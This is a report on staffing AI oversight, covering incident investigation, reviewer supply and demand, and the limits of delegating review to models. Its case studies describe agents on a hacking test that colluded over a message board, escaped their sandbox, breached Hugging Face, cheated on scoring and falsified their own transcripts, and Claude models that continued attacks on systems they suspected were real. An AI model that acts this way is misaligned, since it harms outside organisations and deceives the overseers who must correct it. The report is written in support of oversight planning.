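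The Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for. Its list includes uses in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, but not software development in general, so the oversight duties usually do not cover an AI company's internal coding agents, even though those agents may help build the next frontier model. The duties take effect in stages, so a company has to check which ones already apply.

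Even where the duties apply, the Act does not set a maximum number of decisions per reviewer or a minimum catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that oversight duties like these barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could assign a trained person with full authority to a queue of 500 requests a day. Its log would show a human decision on every request, even if that person caught very few of the dangerous actions. Results from planted cases and records of each reviewer's load would give a regulator much better evidence of whether the oversight works.

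## Investigating incidents

When a monitor catches agents doing serious damage, or another company reports an attack, investigators have to find out what the agents did, why they did it, and whether they are still doing it. They may have only a few days, and most people with the right skills already have other work.

### From the first alert to the report

Someone first has to detect the problem, which includes recognizing that a strange alert matters. Responders then contain it, for example by stopping the agents and canceling their passwords. They also preserve the records before anyone rebuilds a damaged system. Investigators use those records to reconstruct who did what and when, then look for the cause, which may be a faulty test, a missing safeguard or a tendency the model picked up in training. Finally, the company reports to the people affected, and often to regulators and the public.

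Finding the cause can take the most specialized skill. An agent that deletes a database may have misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them, and the list of commands it ran could look the same in either case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers investigating worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. An investigator therefore has to be as ready to accept a benign explanation as to gather evidence against the model.

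This work comes in surges. Suppose a company has four serious incidents a year, and each takes 2,000 hours to investigate. That is 8,000 hours, or four full-time people. But if the company needs answers within two weeks and people work 50 hours a week, each incident takes 20 people. A team of four would need ten weeks. Unless the company pays 20 investigators to wait for the next incident, it has to borrow people from evaluation and monitoring. That work then falls behind just when the company has most reason to doubt its agents.

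Outside investigators have the same problem. METR's *Updates* list an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting and testimony to the US Senate, all released in the ten weeks after METR published its investigation of OpenAI's agents. A METR employee and a colleague from another organization also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system.

### The Hugging Face incident

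In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, working alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead exchanged messages through an internal server, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this.

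About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They believed a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

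Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Before the incident, reviewers could have started their search for broken tasks with those 198.

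People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after the server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and canceled the agents' credentials. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and testing resumed on July 7. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

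More alerts alone would not have prevented this, because OpenAI needed someone who knew about all three discoveries, understood both security and model behavior, and had the authority to stop the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI began its own investigation after an alert on July 19, linked its agents to the attack the next day, and said so publicly on July 21. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Containing the model took longer. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving its family of models, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version.

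OpenAI has since started paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Three teams would need about 13 people, before allowing for holidays or illness. Having staff sleep at home with a pager takes fewer people, but leaves them less of the 30 minutes to investigate.

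OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier page helps only if the person who answers it stops the run, which did not happen on June 27.

The victim of an attack also needs investigators. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from July 9 to 13, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Even at two minutes each, checking them all by hand would take nearly 600 hours.

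### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16 and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

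The three investigators could have read only a small fraction of the transcripts. METR describes most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of only one million tokens has about 750,000 words and takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 person-years. If the investigators worked 12 hours a day, they had 216 hours on site, enough to read four transcripts.

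The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. They chose what to look for, such as attempts to deceive people or to warn them about the attack. A model then searched every transcript, listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, looked up their context, and wrote a report. The investigators ran 12 such searches of all the transcripts, read selected passages themselves, and tried to check the most important claims.

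This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model. At Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, the same money would buy about 4,650 hours of expert work, far fewer than reading the transcripts would take. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, so a search that would have taken ten hours at the original limit could finish in one.

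The delegated work was most convincing where the investigators could check it against known answers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so it was hard to tell which agent had influenced another. Analysis agents helped build a method that estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions to check the method against.

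The investigators ran a similar test to check whether they had enough transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for the author of each. The agent traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely or certain author. With one failure in 100, the investigators could be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the board's messages had an author in their transcripts.

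### Where the analysis agents failed

Other mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When agents searched an earlier, smaller set of transcripts to find out who wrote 15 messages about the attack, they found three authors. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

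The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change to Hugging Face with an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

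A search could also miss behavior that nobody had thought to describe. Some agents had falsified the commands or command results shown in their own transcripts, and an early search for deception missed this. After the investigators came across examples, they searched for tampering and found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Even that search missed some cases they already knew about. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

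The wording of a search also changed the result. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions, some of which included other ways of deceiving the scorer, gave about 50 percent. Choosing between these definitions requires a person who knows how the number will be used.

People remained the bottleneck even with this help. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. These were often hard to understand, and the most important findings were buried in them. At three minutes a page, one person would need more than 50 hours to read them all, about a quarter of the team's time on site. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

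Deception by the analysis agents would have been even harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators never noticed it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have provided a more independent second check, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts with it.

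METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both claims are believable, because a team without AI could have given a reliable account of a few agents but could not have found that 700 had joined the attack.

### The cost of more time and the limits on access

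METR estimates that a rigorous two-month study would use more than $10 million in credits, about 25 times what the six days used. The investigators' pay would be small by comparison. Three people working full-time for two months put in about 1,000 hours, which would cost $86,000 at Mercor's average rate and less than $1 million at ten times that rate.

Few independent organizations could buy that much computing for one case. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and a single study like this would use about a seventh of that. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this investigation but accepted the credits for free. An investigator is less independent if it needs millions of dollars' worth of credits from the company it is investigating.

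OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. The agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13 and left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the questions of whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its desire not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls during editing.

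The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had locked it away after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it meant nobody could rerun the model with, say, a solvable task to see whether the attack would still happen.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the lack of such experiments and argued that using one of the implicated models as the analyst would fail catastrophically if models really were scheming together. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a member of Congress accused OpenAI of limiting independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. Senator Josh Hawley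 also sent 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

The return visits support both sides. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified some records only when OpenAI provided a nearly complete set on the third visit. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, the public would have had a much less complete account. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but an outside investigation should not depend on the company's willingness to do so. More visits also could not have answered the questions that the scope excluded.

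### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and reported on July 30 that in six of them Claude models had reached the real systems of three organizations, according to TechFeed. At ten minutes per run, people would have needed 23,500 hours, or almost 12 person-years, to read them all. Reading a random 5,000 would have taken 833 hours and had only about a one in five chance of including any of the six.

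Programs or models therefore have to do the search in a case like this. Looking for contact with an outside system is also easier than looking for deception, because the contact leaves a trace in network records. Once the search has narrowed the field to six runs, people can study them closely, which takes 300 hours even at 50 hours per run.

Human error partly caused the incidents. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, run by the company Irregular, was misconfigured and had internet access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. TechFeed therefore describes the incidents mainly as a failure of containment.

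That explains only part of the models' behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its task even after concluding that it had probably reached a real system. Anthropic examined four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, and judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

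The two causes need different investigators. A network engineer can find and close the open connection, perhaps within a day. Someone who understands models has to read the reasoning and judge whether Claude was honestly confused or ignored what it had noticed. If the company stops after the engineer's fix, the next faulty environment may produce the same result. Anthropic also asked METR for an independent investigation, which added to the workload of the same small organization.

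### What a team can establish before a deadline

Legal reporting deadlines start long before a company understands an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days from discovery. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

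The table compares these deadlines with OpenAI's progress, counting from July 20, when the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It also gives the hours available to a team of ten working ten hours a day.

| Time allowed | Where and for what | Hours for ten people | Progress in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 100 | Public disclosure of the agents' role |
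| 2 days | EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 200 | Containment under way |
| 72 hours | New York, safety incidents | 300 | Reported shutdown of the model family |
| 5 days | EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 500 | End of training and use of the main model |
| 10 days | EU code, death | 1,000 | Discovery and shutdown of another version |
| 15 days | California, other critical safety incidents; EU code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 1,500 | Outside investigators had transcripts covering about 30% of the activity |

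The laws might not have covered this attack. California's definition, for example, focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make such risks more likely.

In 72 hours, ten people could read either six transcripts of a million tokens each or 1,200 flagged passages at 15 minutes each. If a model had picked the passages well, reading them should be enough to identify the model involved, the systems it reached and most of the victims. A team of three would have 90 hours in total and could read 360 passages, which might be enough for a small incident like Anthropic's. Neither team could say with much confidence why the agents acted as they did.

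Fifteen days would not have been enough to settle that in the Hugging Face case either. More readers would not have solved the main problem, which was that the investigators were still waiting for a complete set of transcripts. OpenAI said these would take substantial extra time to assemble. The code of practice allows for slow answers by setting the deadline for the final report at 60 days after the incident is resolved. METR and OpenAI both published 37 days after July 20.

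AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, specifies what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate. That leaves the method to the company. An early report is more useful if it separates what people have confirmed from what a model has only summarized, and states which records nobody has searched yet.

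A company can save many of those early hours by preparing. It can record the exact time of every action, keep copies of transcripts where agents cannot alter them, and make sure it can collect every transcript from a test with one search. It can also train evaluators and security staff as reserve investigators, and decide in advance which of their regular tasks will stop when an incident begins. If those tasks include checking a model before release, the release should wait until the staff return.

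## How many reviewers exist and how many are needed

When a company moves evaluators onto an incident, it draws on a small pool of people, and nobody keeps a list of them. Job titles don't help much in counting them, because the same title can cover someone who invents training methods and someone who reads transcripts all day. The closest thing to a census covers the whole AI safety field, where most people do research rather than review.

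### The 2025 count and its gaps

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The 2025 analysis listed the organizations in the field and made an intuitive guess at each one's full-time headcount after checking staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list came to 604 people at 67 active organizations.

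The count for AI companies is based partly on research agendas and papers. These sources work for counting researchers but could miss reviewers, since someone who spends the year reading flagged transcripts may publish nothing.

Readers gave several reasons to think the count was too low. The count covers organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, so it leaves out many academics in ordinary computer science departments, company staff who do safety work part of the time, and some Chinese groups. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the survey counted 30. Another noticed that the survey's figures for past years had risen sharply since the 2022 version, and calculated that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the latest figure, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers.

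The larger correction is probably too big. The author explained that the new version credits each organization with its 2025 staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the early years. The survey's growth rate for technical workers of 21 percent a year therefore mostly reflects how often people founded new organizations, and is a poor measure of hiring. If the rate is still right, the 604 technical workers had grown to about 730 by 2026.

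Few of these people review models for a living. The survey lists only three organizations in its evaluations category: METR (31 people), Apollo Research (19) and the technical side of the UK's AI Security Institute (50). The total is 100 people, or 136 including the groups that work on AI security, controlling untrusted models and monitoring their reasoning.

### Headcounts at the main organizations

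METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article. METR's website has since listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. One of the 25 is Ryan Greenblatt, who represented Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation. Hiring someone who already works in AI safety helps METR but doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

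For the other organizations, the available figures are the 2025 survey's guesses.

| Organization | Technical safety staff | Governance staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None listed | 10 |
| European AI Office | None listed | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | None listed |

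The table is a weak guide to 2026. The survey lists the American center and the European office only under governance, so its figures don't show how many of their staff can test a model. By this count, the four companies have 90 technical people in total. Even if the true number is twice that, many of them are researchers who would have to leave other projects to read transcripts.

### Why more applicants do not quickly become more reviewers

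METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds to become many times larger but could not find the people. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job posting from March, offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year, and a job board still listed it in June. The listing may cover several hires, so its three months online don't prove that nobody took the job. An older METR posting offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, and the rise in pay fits Barnes's account. METR's pay is close to what AI companies offer, but it has no shares to give.

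Junior applicants are plentiful. People usually enter technical safety research through fellowships, short programs of supervised research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, about twice the size of the entire field in the 2025 survey. MATS, one of the best-known programs, says 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, this year's graduates across all programs would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field, but less prestigious programs probably place a smaller share of their graduates, and some people may complete more than one fellowship.

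AI safety organizations are short of experienced people who can supervise newcomers. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organizations therefore hire people who need little supervision. The best evidence that someone qualifies is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who has. A three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close guidance.

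This rough calculation assumes that 200 of the 600 technical workers can supervise others, that each can take on two newcomers at a time, and that a newcomer needs three years to learn to work alone. The field could then train 400 newcomers at a time, at most a fifth of this year's fellowship graduates. If 80 percent of them stay, the number of senior people would grow from 200 to 520 in three years, or by about 38 percent a year. Doubling the number of applicants would not change that rate, because it is limited by the number of supervisors.

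AI tools may worsen the shortage of qualified reviewers. The managers told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when model-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. Employers expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. That would remove some of the jobs in which people now learn to judge technical work. Gan raised the same risk about companies in general.

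Reviewers also need skills that few fellowships teach. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on one careers site required information security skills, yet very few programs train people for that work. Investigators who follow an agent through a hacked network need those skills, and so do red-teamers who test for hacking. Both could easily find work outside AI safety.

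Two measures would help sooner than others. Interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let an organization assess four or five times as many candidates. Standard written evaluations from mentors would help employers trust people they have not worked with. Both measures would help employers find people who are already capable, but they would not give senior staff more time to teach.

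### How access and independence shrink the pool

Like the EU's code, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says outside evaluators should have expertise and independence. It also says they should not hold shares in the company.

These conditions rule out most of the 600 technical workers. About 100 of them work at the three evaluation organizations, half for the British government and half at METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic has given full inside access to far fewer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

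Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every frontier company host such a team. If five companies each took six people from METR, they would need 30, more than the 25 technical staff listed on its website. METR would have nobody left to build new tests, and it would have to pull people out of the companies they were monitoring to respond to the next incident.

People with inside access also learn things that other experts cannot check. In November, METR published the results of its team's first study as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Skilled readers outside Anthropic can therefore do little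 to confirm the conclusions, so the six people with access are hard to replace.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

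Under its strict financial rules, METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Social ties are harder to address. In a field of about a thousand people, most of those with the right skills have worked with, lived with or trained alongside someone at a frontier company. A rule as strict as the one for accountants would exclude many of the best evaluators, and most of those who passed it would lack experience with frontier models. A company or regulator could at least keep evaluators from assessing teams that include their friends, and rotate evaluators between companies.

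Anthropic's partnership with Accenture could bring in new people. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, or at least $400 million a year between them. If each evaluator costs an assumed $1 million a year in pay, computing and overhead, $400 million would support 400 people. That is four times the number in the survey's evaluations category, so Accenture would have to train many of them or hire them from other employers.

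Anthropic will pay for this evaluation itself, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is large enough not to depend on a single client, but the team doing the work might exist only because of that client. OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

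Two larger groups could supply some of the missing people. One is the staff of the AI companies, who have the skills but often own shares. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more of them might join if governments set clear rules for oversight. They would still have to give up future shares and sell any they hold in companies they evaluate. The other group audits ordinary algorithms, such as hiring software that may discriminate. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations that did such audits or closely related work. These auditors know how to question a company and document what they find, so they could check whether a developer follows its safety policy. Most would need new training to judge a hacking transcript.

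### Estimating the demand

New laws may soon require more outside review. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit of each company and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. As of mid-November, legislators were still negotiating the final text. Illinois passed a lighter audit requirement in July, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones. Irwin's sources doubt that enough qualified people exist to carry out the stronger requirements.

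The labor needed for oversight as a whole follows from

person-years = sum over tasks of (items × share sent to people × hours per item) / 2,000.

The estimate below covers one large developer for a year. It excludes the experts who grade training data and the professionals who supply human baselines, because few of them could work as investigators. It also excludes the annual compliance audit, which auditors from other fields could do.

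In the table, the share sent to people is 100 percent unless a cell gives another figure.

| Work | Low | Middle | High | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming releases | 4 × 300 h | 8 × 1,000 h | 12 × 3,000 h | Number of releases, scope of exercises |
| Evaluating releases | 4 × 800 h | 8 × 1,600 h | 12 × 3,200 h | Number of releases, team size |
| Reading flagged transcripts | 5.2 million × 0.05% × 0.5 h | 5.2 million × 1% × 0.5 h | 5.2 million × 10% × 0.5 h | Middle and high shares, reading time |
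| Sampling transcripts that the monitor passed | 12,000 × 1/6 h | 30,000 × 1/6 h | 300,000 × 1/6 h | Sample size, reading time |
| Investigating serious incidents | 1 × 2,000 h | 4 × 2,000 h | 12 × 2,000 h | Number of incidents, hours per incident |
| Staffing a post around the clock | None | 1 × 8,760 h | 3 × 8,760 h | Number of posts |
| Outside evaluations | 3 × 480 h | 3 × 480 h | 3 × 1,600 h | Team size, passage of the Massachusetts bill |
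| Outsiders who work inside the company | None | 6 × 2,000 h | 12 × 2,000 h | That the company hosts a team |

Most of the inputs come from cases described earlier. For red-teaming, the low case assumes a 300-hour search for universal jailbreaks per release. The middle case adds a 670-hour biological exercise, for a total rounded up to 1,000 hours, and the high case assumes that much work in each of three areas. The evaluation hours are based on teams of 5, 10 and 20 people who each work the 20 business days in the EU's code. The 5.2 million flags a year and the 0.05 percent that people read in the low case match Anthropic's current practice.

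The outside evaluations also take 20 business days, with three people in the low and middle cases and ten in the high case. Three people would work 480 hours in total. For comparison, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in three weeks, or about 120 hours.

| Person-years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0.6 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
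| Evaluation | 1.6 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Flagged transcripts | 0.7 | 13.0 | 130.0 |
| Random samples | 1.0 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Incidents | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Posts around the clock | 0 | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| Outside evaluators | 0.7 | 6.7 | 14.4 |
| **One developer** | **5.6** | **41** | **232** |
| **Five developers** | **28** | **205** | **1,159** |

The factor of five in the industry row is also an assumption. More than five companies build advanced models, but many run far fewer agents than Anthropic does.

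The estimate depends most on the share of flagged transcripts that people read. Reading them accounts for more than half of the high case, and if people spent half an hour on every flag, one developer would need 1,300 person-years for that task alone. The low case needs few people because it assumes they read almost none of what the monitor flags. A developer may therefore have too few reviewers even if its staff can handle their queue.

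### Comparing supply with demand

Company staff and outside evaluators do different jobs under different rules, so they need separate comparisons. The supply figures are the survey's 2025 guesses.

| | Needed by five developers: low, middle, high | People available |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the companies | 24, 171, 1,087 | About 90 technical safety staff at four companies |
| Independent evaluators | 4, 34, 72 | About 50 at METR and Apollo Research |

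In the middle case, the companies need almost twice as many reviewers as they had technical safety staff in 2025, so they couldn't fill the posts even if all of those staff stopped doing research. If the survey missed half of the staff, the true number would be about 180, just enough. The outside evaluators need 34 reviewers and have 50 staff, but the 50 include managers and operations staff, and they also develop tests, study safeguards and investigate incidents. METR and Apollo would have to give up most of that other work.

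Releases and incidents also cause brief surges in demand that annual totals don't show. During a surge, a company with 41 reviewers needs many more. The UK AI Security Institute could lend some of its 50 technical staff, but it answers to a government with its own priorities.

A company could improve this estimate by replacing its assumptions with figures from the company's own records. Reading time is probably the most valuable figure to measure. If each flagged transcript took two hours to read instead of half an hour, the middle case for one developer would rise from 41 person-years to 80.

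### Published estimates of the gap

Other estimates usually start from jobs or comparisons rather than from the work to be done. The Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Talent Supply/Demand Gap Model*, which is machine-written, estimates that 300 to 800 positions are unfilled and that training programs produce 220 to 450 researchers a year when the field needs 500 to 1,500. The training figure is hard to reconcile with 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates, unless the model counts only a small minority of them as researchers. Its numbers are not reliable enough for planning hiring.

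Even an accurate count of vacancies would be a poor measure of need. A company that has decided to read only 50 flagged transcripts a week has no vacancy for someone to read the next thousand. An organization that hires only people who need no supervision may leave a post open that it could fill if it had time to train someone.

In the comments on the 2025 survey, its author compared AI safety with large scientific projects and suggested that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The figures for those projects came from ChatGPT. The comparison is also of limited use for oversight, because the human genome was a fixed amount of material to sequence, while the amount of AI work to review can grow. Neev Parikh of METR told Business Insider that he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people. His remark indicates how short-staffed METR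 feels, but it doesn't measure the shortage.

Past forecasts have had mixed results. The model behind the 2022 survey predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, but the new count was 604, partly because it included organizations the author had missed before. MATS Research has not formally checked the predictions in its 2024 hiring report, but its impression is that they were roughly right.

### When the work grows faster than the staff

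All of these estimates describe a single year. If the hours per item stay the same, the share of items that people can review changes each year by

new share / old share = growth factor of staff / growth factor of volume.

If volume grows fourfold a year and staff grow by 25 percent, the share that humans review must fall each year to about 31 percent of its previous level (1.25 / 4). The fourfold growth is an assumption, and the staff figure is slightly higher than the 21 percent in the 2025 survey.

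The table applies this to the flagged transcripts in the middle case.

| Year | Flagged transcripts | Full-time readers | Share people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.2 million | 13 | 1% |
| 1 | 21 million | 16 | 0.31% |
| 2 | 83 million | 20 | 0.10% |
| 3 | 333 million | 25 | 0.03% |

By the third year, the company has nearly doubled its readers, and they read about twice as many transcripts as before. It would need 832 readers to keep reading 1 percent of transcripts. Either doubling the staff overnight or teaching everyone to read twice as fast would delay the decline in that share by only about seven months.

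The software company that He and colleagues studied provides a test of this rule. Under the rule, the growth in its pull requests and reviewers should have reduced the share of changes with careful human review to about 48 percent of its earlier level. The share with a written comment from a person fell to 54 percent of its earlier level.

Reviewing a smaller share does not always make oversight worse, since the precision of a random audit barely depends on volume. But if agents keep misbehaving at the same rate, the number of harmful cases grows with volume. A company that confirms 10 serious cases this year would have 640 in the third year, and somebody would have to act on each one. The human workload will stay level only if the agents become safer about as fast as the company adds more of them.

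### The limit on what delegation can save

A company can also have models do part of each review. Suppose a review takes T hours and a fraction h of that time must stay human. With C hours available, people could complete C / T reviews before and can complete C / (h × T) afterward, so

increase in output ≤ 1 / h.

The limit applies when the model's share of the work takes people no time. If they spend a further fraction c of the original time checking the model, the increase is only 1 / (h + c).

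Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours: 10 to decide what to test, 30 to set up the software, 40 to read transcripts and 20 to interpret the results. If a model takes over the setup and the reading, 30 hours remain, and the team can do at most 3.3 times as many evaluations. If people spend 10 hours checking the model's work, they can do 2.5 times as many.

With volume growing fourfold and staff by 25 percent each year, the ratio of work to staff grows by a factor of 3.2 annually. Any fixed value of h therefore delays a shortage of reviewers for only a limited time.

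| Fraction that stays human | Maximum increase in output | Time until growth uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7 months |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 4 years |

To keep up for longer, the company has to keep lowering h, which is harder for some parts of the work than others. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, so for now people would still have to spend the 10 hours deciding what to test. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a company may find out only months later, after an incident, that an evaluation measured the wrong thing.

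The limit can also be lower than 1/h if different people do different parts of the work. In the example, suppose a senior evaluator does the 30 hours of planning and interpretation, and two junior colleagues do the other 70. If the senior evaluator is already fully booked, handing the 70 hours to a model will not produce any more evaluations. The company will save two salaries, but it will have nobody in training to become the next senior evaluator.

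## Testing whether a model can take over a review task

Handing a review task to a model frees experts' time, but it makes oversight worse if the model misses more harm than the people it replaces. A company can test for this before the handover. The test also needs experts, so the company should decide what counts as passing before they start reviewing.

### Defining the error and building the cases

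The company first has to choose which mistake it most wants to avoid. For a model that reads flagged transcripts, this is usually a miss, because a false alarm takes half an hour of a person's time, while a miss may leave an agent free to continue an attack. False alarms matter more for a model that approves actions one at a time, since frequently interrupted users are tempted to switch the check off.

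Agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of how often a model misses harmful transcripts or flags harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. A model that clears all 1,000 will agree with a perfect reviewer 98 percent of the time and miss every harmful one. The company therefore needs to measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

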